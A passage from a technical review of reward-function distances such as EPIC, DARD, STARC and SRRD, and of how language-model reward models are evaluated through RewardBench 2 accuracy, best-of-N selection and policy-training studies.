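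A stronger optimiser can also show that a reward is better than it seemed. The sparse reward for the combination lock looks useless when the learner explores at random, but a program that records which moves worked learns from it as fast as from the shaped reward. Rejecting the sparse reward after testing it only with random exploration would mistake the learner's weakness for a fault in the reward.

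Whether to include the training algorithm in the comparison therefore depends on how long the result has to remain valid. For a single product with a fixed training procedure, only the trained policies matter. If others will use the reward, or if it will be used for retraining with better algorithms or larger budgets, a test with today's algorithm can rank the rewards in the wrong order. Testing with several algorithms and budgets helps to show whether returns under R_A start to fall as optimisation of R_B improves, but it can't cover algorithms that don't exist yet.

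The regret bound for STARC distances offers some protection here, because it applies to the trained policies however they were found. If π̂_B earns at least as much under R_B as π̂_A does, then the gap J_A(π̂_A) − J_A(π̂_B) is at most U times the range of returns times the distance between the rewards. The experimenter can check this condition as before, by evaluating both policies under R_B. If it fails, π̂_A is a better policy under R_B than the one found by training on R_B. If it holds, the bound is useful only if the experimenter knows U and U is small enough.

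## Whether reward distances predict what trained policies do

The regret bounds for EPIC and STARC are usually too loose to show whether a particular learned reward is safe to optimise. A reward distance could still be useful if small distances reliably predicted good policies in practice. The researchers who proposed these distances tested this in experiments published between 2020 and 2025.

### Equivalent rewards on a line

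Gleave and colleagues (2020) compared EPIC with the two simpler distances mentioned earlier, Episode Return Correlation (ERC) and Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC). ERC is the Pearson distance between episode returns under R_A and R_B.

NPEC is based on N(R_A, R_B), the distance from R_B to the closest shaped and rescaled version of R_A:

NPEC(R_A, R_B) = N(R_A, R_B) / N(0, R_B),

where 0 is the reward function that is zero everywhere. The division makes the result independent of the scale of R_B, because doubling R_B doubles both numbers. Rescaling both rewards freely would not work, since we could shrink any two rewards towards zero until they were almost identical.

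In the PointMass task, a point accelerates left or right along a line and tries to reach the middle. A sparse reward gives 1 within 0.05 of the middle and 0 elsewhere, and a dense reward adds potential shaping based on the distance to the middle. The two rewards are equivalent, so the correct distance between them is zero. EPIC's estimate was below 0.001, while NPEC gave 0.58 and ERC gave 0.56. ERC failed because the starting position was random, and NPEC failed because its search did not reach the best potential.

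Gleave and colleagues also timed 25 comparisons among five PointMass rewards and estimated how long it would take to train policies on all five with PPO instead.

| Method | Time | Widest 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, small sample | 17 seconds | 0.023 |
| EPIC, full sample | 1.9 hours | 0.006 |
| ERC | 23 minutes | 0.016 |
| NPEC | 8.3 hours | 0.316 |
| Training policies, three seeds per reward | 4.1 hours | – |

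These times come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 31 hours for NPEC and under two hours for EPIC. By either figure, NPEC took longer than training the policies. The full EPIC calculation was only about twice as fast as training, but the small-sample calculation was more than 800 times faster than training and precise enough for most purposes. EPIC's advantage grows with the number of training runs. With 100 seeds per reward, training would take about 137 hours.

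NPEC did worse on simulated robots, where its estimates often exceeded 1, its theoretical maximum. ERC had one advantage over EPIC on the one-legged robot Hopper. EPIC gave a distance of around 0.71, which means no correlation, between any running reward and any backflip reward, while ERC gave a lower distance when both rewarded movement in the same direction.

### Learned rewards in a maze

PointMass only tests whether a distance is near zero between rewards that we already know to be equivalent. To find out whether EPIC predicts behaviour, Gleave and colleagues used PointMaze, where a simulated ball has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned four reward functions from artificial data based on the true reward. One came from regression on the reward values, another from comparisons between short stretches of behaviour, and two from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL),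 which learns from demonstrations. One of the AIRL rewards could depend only on the state, and the other could also depend on the action.

They then trained new policies on each reward with nine seeds, first in the original maze and then in a test maze where the wall had moved. The table gives average returns under the true reward, where numbers closer to zero are better. The distances use only transitions from the original maze.

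| Reward used for training | EPIC distance from true reward | Return, original maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00004 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

EPIC clearly separated the two good rewards from the two bad ones, even for a maze that its calculation did not use. A policy trained in the original maze would have been a poor basis for judging the rewards in this one, because it runs into the moved wall.

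However, four rewards in two widely separated groups are not much evidence about finer differences. In the test maze, the preference reward gave better policies than the regression reward, although it was twice as far from the true reward. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two returns don't overlap. Gleave and colleagues also measured distance and regret at many points while the rewards were still being learned, and the two fell together, but they again calculated regret from trained policies.

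Policies trained on the preference reward even did better in the test maze than policies trained on the true reward. No policy can beat the optimal policy for the true reward, so the policies trained on the true reward must have fallen short of the optimum by at least about 1.5 on average. Regret can't be negative, so the observed gap in returns has the wrong sign as an estimate of regret here.

EPIC was less sensitive than the other distances to the choice of transitions. Gleave and colleagues repeated the calculation with transitions from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of both. EPIC ranked the four learned rewards in the same order each time, and its values changed by less than a factor of two. With transitions from the random policy, the NPEC distance from the true reward was 96 times as large for the state-only AIRL reward as for the preference reward. With expert transitions,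 that ratio fell to 2, and the same ratio for ERC fell from 22 to 1.5.

With very narrow coverage, EPIC ranked two rewards in the wrong order. When the transitions came only from a tiny square away from the goal, the regression reward had a larger distance (0.705) than the state-and-action AIRL reward (0.558), although policies trained on the regression reward were far better.

### Rewards that work for only one policy

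AIRL trains a policy, called the generator, to imitate an expert, while training a reward function to give high rewards to the expert's moves and low rewards to the generator's. By the end of training, the generators earned −5.43 with the state-only reward and −5.05 with the state-and-action reward, about as much as policies trained on the true reward. But when Gleave and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on the finished rewards, the average returns were only −27.3 and −30.7.

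They suggest that the rewards are reasonable for the moves the generator makes but fail for the different moves of a policy trained from scratch. This could happen because the reward only has to correct the generator's current mistakes. If the generator often enters a dead end early in training, the reward for going there falls until the generator stops. After that, no new data come from the dead end, and later changes to the network may raise the reward there again. This doesn't affect the generator, but a new policy may enter the dead end and stay there.

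Alternatively, the rewards may have been sound and the new policies may have trained badly. Evaluating both policies under the finished reward could reveal this, but the published results give returns only under the true reward. But the large EPIC distances make a faulty reward more likely, because they don't depend on how well the new policies trained.

The rollout method can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same reward. An experimenter who evaluated only the generators would accept both AIRL rewards, but one who retrained policies on those rewards would reject them.

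### Mirage

Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward function, Mirage, to make their own distance misleading. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a larger reward than at the goal. Policies trained on Mirage earned −30.4 in the original maze and −29.1 in the test maze.

| Source of the transitions | EPIC distance of Mirage | EPIC distance of regression reward |
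|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| Expert policy | 0.00005 | 0.034 |
| Mixture of the two | 0.397 | 0.026 |
| Independent random states | 0.00006 | 0.398 |

Mirage looked better than any of the learned rewards on transitions from a random or an expert policy, because the random policy rarely got past the wall and the expert went straight to the goal. The mixture switched between the two policies with probability 0.05 at each step, so it often rounded the wall and then moved randomly, which took it near the spot. Drawing states independently at random covers a wide area, but most of the resulting transitions are impossible jumps, and this sample also failed to reveal the fault.

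A larger sample from the same source may not help much. If one in a million of a policy's transitions is near the spot, a sample of 32,768 has about a 3 per cent chance of including one.

The same limit applies to every test that treats the reward as a black box, including the rollout method. That method caught the fault in Mirage only because the new policies behaved badly. It would have missed the fault if training had got stuck near the goal, or if the test maze had blocked the way to the spot. But the rollout method is more likely than a fixed sample from a random policy to find places where the reward is wrongly high, because training moves the policy toward high rewards.

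An experimenter could combine the two approaches by training a policy on the learned reward and adding its transitions to the EPIC sample. This reintroduces policy training, although the policy doesn't have to be optimal. The mixture that detected Mirage already relied on policy training, because its expert was trained with PPO on the true reward. When the true reward is unknown, the expert data would have to come from another source, such as human demonstrations.

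### Impossible and missing transitions

In 2022, Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD, a reward distance that mostly avoids impossible transitions, on two simulated tasks. In Bouncing Balls, an agent crosses a scene to reach a goal while avoiding moving balls. In Reacher, a robot arm tries to touch a target. The researchers learned one reward by regression on ordinary transitions, another by regression on data that included impossible jumps, and a third from preferences. They then trained policies on each reward with five seeds. The distances below use transitions from a random policy.

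| Task | Reward used for training | DARD distance | EPIC distance | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Bouncing Balls | Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Regression with impossible jumps | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 |
| Bouncing Balls | Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Reacher | Regression | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
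| Reacher | Regression with impossible jumps | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Reacher | Preferences | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

The two regression rewards in Bouncing Balls gave equally good policies, but their EPIC distances differed by a factor of almost 50 because of jumps that no policy can make. In Reacher, the preference reward was slightly closer to the true reward in EPIC distance than the ordinary regression reward was, but policies trained on the preference reward earned less than half as much.

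DARD ranked these two rewards correctly, but the size of its distances poorly predicted how much the return would fall. In Reacher, the return fell from 82 to 33 when the distance rose from 0.050 to 0.064. In Bouncing Balls, the return fell by only a tenth when the distance rose from 0.028 to 0.110. Someone who saw a distance of 0.064 in a new task could not tell from it whether to expect a large or small loss of return.

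Wulfe and colleagues also included a Pearson distance that doesn't remove shaping. In Bouncing Balls, it was 0.642 for both the regression reward and a shaped copy of the true reward, so it was mostly measuring the shaping. Replacing DARD's transition model with a learned one made little difference in most cases, but in Reacher with expert transitions it lowered the distance for the regression reward from 0.184 to 0.143.

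Each distance has done well in an environment where the other struggled. The Bouncing Balls test favoured DARD. In that test, Wulfe and colleagues deliberately gave the networks the squared distance between the two states as an input, which takes extreme values for impossible jumps. EPIC's errors were smaller than DARD's in Reacher, where the networks had the same kind of inputs as in the PointMaze study. Wulfe and colleagues also report that DARD works poorly in PointMaze.

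In Bouncing Balls, training on the true reward gave the lowest return, 9.6, because Wulfe and colleagues had fitted the regression rewards to a shaped version of the true reward that was easier to learn from. Treating 9.6 as the best possible return would give every learned reward negative regret.

EPIC has a different problem when the reward values come from a recorded dataset, because the dataset may lack many of the transitions the formula needs. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, showed this in a simulation with eight states and one action. They gave every transition a reward of 1, added a random potential shaping, and calculated EPIC's adjusted reward for one transition. They repeated this 1,000 times with different potentials. If the shaping cancels, the result is zero every time.

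The standard deviation of the results was zero when every transition was available, 2.84 when a third were missing, and 7.36 when 77 per cent were missing.

Much of the error arises because the usual estimate divides by the number of possible transitions, even when the data include fewer. If shaping lowers the reward for leaving a state by 16, the average reward for leaving that state should also fall by 16, which cancels the change. But if the data include only two of the eight possible transitions, the sum of their rewards falls by 32, and dividing by 8 lowers the average by only 4. The remaining 12 stays in the adjusted reward.

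Dividing by 2 would fix this example, but the potentials would still not fully cancel if the two available transitions led to states with unusually high or low potentials. Nyanhongo and colleagues propose the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), which adds four averages that follow the recorded transitions one step further. They report that SRRD also does better than EPIC and DARD on sparse data when all three use unbiased averages.

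The extra averages in SRRD and DARD require many more reward evaluations. With N transitions for the comparison and N state-action pairs for the averages, EPIC takes on the order of N² evaluations, while SRRD and DARD take on the order of N³. At the sample size of the full EPIC calculation, SRRD and DARD would need about 35 trillion evaluations, so anyone who uses them this way will need a much smaller sample.

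Nyanhongo and colleagues tested SRRD against EPIC and DARD in seven domains, including the strategy game StarCraft II and a database of hospital records. In their last experiment, they learned rewards from the behaviour of different agents and used the distances to identify which agent each reward came from. SRRD was better at grouping rewards from the same agent and separating those from different agents. This is a practical way to use a reward distance without knowing the regret. But two agents may have different habits that don't lower their return, so telling them apart doesn't show how much return one would lose by optimising the other's reward.

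### Random environments with known regret

None of these experiments compared a distance with exact regret. Skalse and colleagues made that comparison in 2023, up to a small simulation error, in environments small enough to solve. They generated 192 random MDPs, each with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. Each action usually leads to one of about five states.

The experiment used 16 pairs of random rewards for each environment. The first reward in each pair was changed into the second in 16 equal steps, and the result of each step was compared with the first reward, giving 49,152 comparisons across all environments. Without the intermediate steps, almost every comparison would have been between unrelated rewards, with similarly large distances between them.

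They found the best and worst policies by value iteration, then estimated the returns by simulating one episode from each starting state. To measure regret, they took the fraction of the range between the worst and best returns that is lost by optimising the second reward when the first matters, and averaged it with the fraction lost in the reverse case.

Skalse and colleagues studied 223 measures, including regret itself. They built them by combining different ways to remove shaping, rescale the result and measure the difference. The table gives the correlation with regret, first with the Euclidean norm for both rescaling and measuring the difference, and then with the best combination of norms they tried.

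| How the reward is adjusted | Euclidean norm | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.876 |
| Full VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 |

Removing the shaping clearly helps, and STARC has a clear lead with the Euclidean norm. That lead almost disappears with the best norms, and a measure that isn't a STARC distance scores highest. Many of the best combinations weight each transition by its probability, so they ignore impossible transitions. This weighting probably explains part of STARC's lead over standard EPIC and DARD.

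The stronger argument for STARC is that its performance depends less on the choice of norms. The correlation for full VAL ranged from 0.707 to 0.873 across all versions that rescale the reward, while EPIC's ranged from 0.052 to 0.830. A user in a new environment can't check which norms work best without computing regret, so this consistency matters more than a small difference between the top scores.

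A correlation of 0.856 still leaves a lot of uncertainty about the regret for any particular pair of reward functions. If it is a linear correlation, the distance accounts for about 73 per cent of the variation in regret, compared with 61 per cent for standard EPIC.

The design of the study may also raise all of these correlations. As we move from one reward towards the other, both the distance and the regret tend to rise from near zero, so even a crude distance will correlate with regret. This doesn't affect the comparison between the measures, because they were all tested on the same pairs. But the correlation may be lower for learned rewards, whose faults can be concentrated in a few places, as in Mirage.

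### Estimating STARC in a larger environment

Skalse and colleagues also applied a STARC distance to Reacher, where states have 11 continuous dimensions and actions have two. They could no longer compute the values of a policy exactly, so they trained a neural network to predict the values of a random policy. They then estimated the distance between the true reward and four others:

- 0.90 for a copy of the true reward with potential shaping;
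- 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target;
- 1.38 for a random reward;
- 1.71 for the true reward with its sign reversed.

The estimated distances are in the expected order, but the distance should be 0 for the shaped copy and 2 for the reversed reward. The cosine of the angle between two vectors of length 1 at a distance d is 1 − d²/2, so the estimates imply cosines of about 0.60 and −0.46 instead of 1 and −1. Skalse and colleagues think this happens because the calculation adds up absolute differences, so random errors accumulate instead of cancelling.

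They consider this acceptable for ranking rewards. That is reasonable if the errors affect all the rewards about equally, but one learned reward may contain more shaping than another, which gives the network larger values to estimate and cancel. A learned reward with an estimated distance of 0.9 could therefore be perfect or seriously flawed. An experimenter can add shaped copies of the true reward as controls, which at least shows how large the estimate can be when the correct distance is zero.

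Nyanhongo and colleagues object that computing any values goes against the purpose of a direct comparison, because evaluating a policy can take about as much computation as value iteration. The two do take similar amounts of computation in a small tabular environment. Evaluating a random policy is still easier than finding an optimal one in a large environment, but the estimates can be too inaccurate to tell whether two rewards are equivalent, as they were in Reacher.

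### Checking a distance without knowing the regret

Skalse and colleagues didn't train policies on the Reacher rewards, so they checked the distances only against the order they expected. In PointMaze and Bouncing Balls, the distances were checked against trained policies, which weren't necessarily optimal. Nobody can compute exact regret in such environments, because it requires the optimal policies. Reward distances are attractive because they avoid computing those policies, but without the policies it's hard to find out how well the distances work.

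A correlation between reward distance and the return of trained policies is still evidence that the distance predicts regret. Random training failures weaken this correlation, so a strong one is unlikely to be an accident. But some failures may not be random. A very noisy learned reward could be far from the true reward and also hard to train on, even if its optimal policy is good. The distance would then predict how well training goes rather than the regret of the optimal policy.

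Trained policies are more useful for showing that a distance is too small. The policies trained on Mirage earned about 25 less under the true reward than those trained on the true reward. If they also earned at least as much under Mirage as those policies did, which is easy to check, this counts as regret under the wider definition, and the distance of 0.00005 computed from expert transitions failed to predict it. But if trained policies lose little, that doesn't show that a small distance is right, because a better optimiser may still find a policy that loses a lot.

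Exact tests could also go well beyond 32 states. Researchers could measure whether the correlations hold as environments grow and when rewards are learned instead of random. They could also test the correlations in larger environments built around a known optimal policy. Such tests would show how sampling errors grow with the size of the environment. The 32-state study avoided sampling errors by calculating the distances from full tables.

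It would also help if researchers who aren't proposing their own distance ran these tests. Gleave is an author of both the EPIC and STARC papers. The DARD and SRRD papers share no authors with the EPIC paper, but each compared EPIC with a new distance it was proposing.

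## How language-model reward models are compared in practice

Developers of language models train a reward model, usually a neural network that scores responses, and then train the language model to earn high scores. They evaluate the reward model mainly by its ranking accuracy, the share of test cases in which it scores the better response above the worse ones. This test does not require training a policy or computing an optimal one, but it is useful only if it predicts how a policy trained on the reward model will behave.

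### From scores to a policy

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. We can model this as an MDP in which the state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. Each transition adds that token to the text, so we know the transition function exactly, at least until a user replies. Reward models usually score only the finished response, so we can also treat the whole response as a single action. The difficulty is the number of possible responses, which is 10²⁵⁶⁰ for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a length of 512.

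Most reward models learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use the standard Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that response y₁ is preferred to y₂ is

exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))).

The predicted probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give the first response a probability of 0.73, and so do scores of 102 and 101. Adding the same amount to every score for one prompt therefore doesn't change a reward model's predictions. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that it doesn't change the best policy either. The prompt is the starting state, so the addition is a simple case of potential shaping.

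To train the policy, developers sample responses to many prompts, score them, and adjust the network so that responses with above-average scores become more likely. They usually also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because the reward model may give meaningless scores to text unlike its training data.

### The best policy under a penalty

For a single prompt, the policy π should maximise

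Σ π(y)r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where π_ref is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π_ref, which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, we solve the formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

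β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is never positive, so the maximum is at π = π*.

Suppose there are only three responses, and the starting model rarely gives the best one.

| Response | Reward | Starting model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.0004 |
| Decent | 1 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
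| Excellent | 3 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.99 |

For β = 1, the unnormalized weights are 0.70 × 1, 0.29 × 2.72 and 0.01 × 20.1, so Z = 1.69. A weaker penalty moves the policy further towards the excellent response.

Halving the KL penalty coefficient β has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling every reward. With β fixed, r and 2r therefore lead to different policies, even though the EPIC and STARC distances between them are zero. Anyone who compares reward models by training policies on them has to put the models' scores on a common scale first.

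The formula also gives the regret from optimising r_B when the goal is r_A. If the penalty counts as part of the objective, this regret is exactly β KL(π*_B‖π*_A). Suppose r_B gives the three responses rewards of 0, 2 and 1. With β = 1, the optimal policy for r_B gives them probabilities of 0.24, 0.75 and 0.01, and the regret is 0.20.

### Why the formula is hard to use

We can list three responses, but in practice the constant Z is a sum over every possible response, and there are too many to list. Yu and colleagues describe a similar constant in inverse reinforcement learning, which researchers compute exactly in small discrete problems and estimate from samples in continuous ones.

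Rejection sampling draws from π* without computing Z. We sample a response y from the starting model and keep it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward any response earns. We repeat this until we keep a response. The average number of attempts is the optimal policy's probability of the best response divided by the starting model's probability of it. In the example with β = 0.25, this is 0.99/0.01 = 99.

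Suppose the starting model gives a good response once in a billion attempts, and good responses have a reward of 1 while all others have a reward of 0. Malik and colleagues train with β = 0.05, which makes exp(1/β) about 485 million. The optimal policy then gives a good response about a third of the time, but rejection sampling takes about 330 million attempts for each response it keeps. If the starting model gave a good response once in a hundred attempts, rejection sampling would take only about 100 attempts.

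Choosing one token at a time doesn't remove the problem. Let W(text) be the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's possible endings for a text, weighted by their probability. The optimal probability of a token is its probability under the starting model times W(text with the token)/W(text so far). But if only one ending in a billion is good, we have to find that ending to estimate W. Partial credit for near misses can guide the search, as it did for the combination lock, but a reward model may not give any.

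The same difficulty limits how well we can compare reward models without training a policy. We could sample responses from the starting model once, score them with both r_A and r_B, and use the weights exp(r_A/β) and exp(r_B/β) to estimate the regret. This works well when β is large but not when it is small, because then nearly all the weight is on responses that the sample probably doesn't include.

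### The cost of training a policy for every reward model

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained policies for every pairing of 13 reward models with four small language models of one to three billion parameters. They used three random seeds per pairing, for a total of 156 runs. Each run went through about 9,800 prompts twice and sampled four responses per prompt each time, producing about 78,000 responses of up to 512 tokens. Each run used two or four H100 processors, which are expensive data-centre chips. Together, the runs generated about 12 million responses.

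Some training runs use far more responses. In another experiment, Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps, with 16 prompts per step and 96 responses per prompt, for a total of about 1.5 million responses.

Ranking accuracy takes much less work to measure, because the responses and labels already exist. With 500 prompts and two responses each, a reward model has to compute 1,000 scores, and nobody has to generate text. Malik and colleagues say that a good benchmark should save researchers the work of running the full experiments. They trained 120 reward models but used only 17 for policy training. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses seven such benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, to compare methods of training reward models.

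### What RewardBench 2 measures

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70 per cent are previously unreleased questions that people typed into a chat system, which reduces the risk that a reward model has seen them in training.

| Domain | Prompts | Response that should score highest |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | One without factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | One that obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u |
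| Math | 183 | A correct solution |
| Safety | 450 | A proper refusal |
| Focus | 495 | One that answers the question asked |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several equally good answers |

In every domain except Ties, the reward model scores one right response and three wrong ones, so random guessing gets 25 per cent. A typical Ties question is "Name a colour of the rainbow", which has several right answers. In this domain, the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones.

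The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. The best reward model in the paper's table scores 84.1 overall, but only 66.3 in precise instruction following. That domain has only 160 prompts, so an accuracy near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 4 points, and small differences between reward models in that domain mean little.

### Best-of-N selection

In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This doesn't involve training the language model, so the same responses can be used to test any number of reward models. Malik and colleagues generated 16 responses per prompt for seven standard tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge, then used 113 reward models to choose among them. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average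 quality of its choices was 0.87.

The correlation is strong, but the two tests are similar, because in both the reward model chooses from a few responses supplied to it. Best-of-16 selection can't search for responses that the language model rarely writes. In the example with three responses, it would return the excellent one only 15 per cent of the time, because the 16 samples would not include it the rest of the time. If a reward model wrongly gives a very high score to a response with a probability of one in a million, that response will appear among the samples for about one prompt in 62,500. Training can make such a response more common once it has been sampled.

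Best-of-N also uses only the order of the scores. It selects the same response whether a reward model scores three responses 0, 1 and 3 or 0, 0.01 and 0.02, but training on these different scores can produce very different policies.

### Policies trained on 17 reward models

Malik and colleagues tested this with PPO. They started every run from the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, and reported the best version saved during training across a range of settings. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A related model, which its developers trained on preference data without a separate reward model, averaged 60.3.

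Among reward models suited to the policy, RewardBench 2 scores could roughly identify the worst ones but were little help in comparing the rest. Models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the related model.

Some higher-scoring reward models, built on a different version of the language model than the policy, did much worse. Both descend from Llama 3.1 8B, but the policy comes from the Tulu branch and these reward models from Meta's Instruct branch. With the same preference data, the best Instruct-based reward model scored 72.8 on RewardBench 2, while the best one built on Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 68.2. Yet Instruct-based reward models often failed to improve the policy at all, even with a weaker penalty. Performance also fell when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts.

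Another benchmark would not have helped much, because RewardBench 2 scores across these 17 reward models had a correlation of at least 0.89 with four other sets of benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model, instead of using the finished reward model.

### Why accuracy can miss what matters for training

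Accuracy doesn't measure how spread out a reward model's scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) found that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the policy's responses, even if it ranks them correctly. Malik and colleagues and Shang and colleagues both cite the paper.

We can see why in a policy with a separate adjustable number for each response, as in the softmax method from earlier. The gradient for response y is π(y)(r(y) − V), where V is the policy's average reward. The sum of the squares of these gradients can't exceed the variance of the reward, so learning is slow when the variance is low. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would help if they were close together for every prompt, but if they were much closer together for one prompt than for the rest, the other prompts would still dominate the updates.

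Shang and colleagues study a different effect, in which a correct reward can slow training. In one of their experiments, the best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.05, while a mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 0.5. Three bad responses share the remaining probability of 0.45, and each has a reward of −1. Because the average reward is zero, the gradient for each response is its probability times its reward, which is 0.05 for the best response and 0.4 for the mediocre one. The policy therefore shifts towards the mediocre response and stays there for a long time.

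Suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of −1. The average falls to −0.9, and the gradients become 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 for the best response and 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05 for the mediocre one. The policy now moves straight towards the best response. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start.

The two rewards have the same optimal policy, so the regret is zero. But their STARC distance, computed with a uniformly random policy and the Euclidean norm, is about 0.82 out of 2 because the faulty reward no longer separates mediocre responses from bad ones. Shang and colleagues point out that existing reward distances ignore such effects on training. The distance is still a useful warning here, since training with the faulty reward would not teach a policy that can't produce the best response to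 favor the mediocre one over a bad one.

### A trained policy as the final test

Shang and colleagues used their 156 training runs to test whether accuracy predicts training gains. The training method, RLOO, compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of the true reward, both to measure how much each policy had improved and to determine which responses in the accuracy tests were better.

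We calculated the rank correlation between accuracy and improvement from the rounded figures in the paper's tables. A value of 1 means that ranking the 13 reward models by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by improvement, and −1 means that it gives the reverse order.

| Starting model | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 prompts | Accuracy on the policy's training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | −0.2 | 0.1 |
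| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Accuracy on the training prompts was a better predictor for all four models, but still a poor one. On RewardBench 2 prompts, three of the correlations were negative.

The effect of training with a reward model can depend heavily on the starting model. Of the 13 reward models, internlm2-1_8b-reward gave the largest improvement for OLMo but the smallest for the other three starting models, and it made Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3 much worse than before training. Its ordinary accuracy on the training prompts was 0.828 in every case because that figure doesn't depend on the policy, and no measure that ignores the starting model could have predicted both results.

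Shang and colleagues propose a version of accuracy that depends on the starting model. They sample ten responses per prompt from that model and average their scores. If all the worse responses in a test case score below this average, a wrong ranking doesn't count as an error, because training is unlikely to make those responses more common. This version usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4. They still had to train a policy on every reward model to measure that correlation.

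### How far the two studies conflict

| | Malik and colleagues | Shang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | One, with 8 billion parameters | Four, with 1 to 3 billion |
| Reward models | 17, which split text into tokens as the policy does | 13 |
| Training | PPO, β = 0.05 | RLOO, β = 0.01 |
| Figure reported for each reward model | Best saved version across settings | Mean of three seeds |
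| Measure of success | Average on nine tasks | Increase in ArmoRM's score |
| RewardBench 2 accuracy | Original labels | ArmoRM's labels, without Ties |

The correlation of 0.87 is for best-of-N selection and the negative correlations are for training, so they don't contradict each other. Both studies found that training with a reward model that scores high on RewardBench 2 doesn't reliably produce a good policy.

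The two studies disagree about reward models with low benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues found that these produced worse policies. In Shang and colleagues' experiments, RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest listed RewardBench 2 score, 30.6, but gave the second-largest improvement for two of the four starting models. Prompt difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. RM-Gemma-2B correctly ranked 78 per cent of the response pairs on the training prompts, so it may rank ordinary responses well enough but fail on the benchmark's deliberately hard ones.

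The results also depend on the choice of ArmoRM as the true reward. Shang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3.2-1B with a Skywork-V2 reward model as the judge instead. RM-Gemma-2B fell from third place to second-last, and the five other Skywork-V2 reward models, which had ranked fifth to ninth under ArmoRM, took the top five places. By our calculation, the correlation between improvement and ordinary accuracy on the training prompts rose from −0.1 to about 0.8. Reward models from the same family as the judge probably agree with it both in the accuracy test and in training, so the high correlation may not carry over to human judgments. But the rise also weakens the evidence against accuracy from the low correlations under ArmoRM.

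The effect of lineage doesn't show up clearly in these experiments either. Under ArmoRM, the Skywork-V2 reward models built on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B improved the Llama-3.2-1B policy equally, by 0.390. For the Qwen3-1.7B policy, the Llama-based reward model did slightly better than the Qwen3-based one, with 2.213 against 2.203. This comparison is small and uses a different measure of success, so it doesn't refute Malik and colleagues' finding, but the finding may not hold for every pair of models.

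### What a trained policy establishes

A training run shows the policy that one algorithm reached from one starting model. This is enough for a developer who will use that algorithm and starting model, but it doesn't show what the optimal policy would do.

Shang and colleagues give an example of two rewards that have the same optimal policies. They asked Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 only if both were satisfied. When a response can satisfy both constraints, an optimal policy under either reward always does so, and therefore has zero regret under the other.

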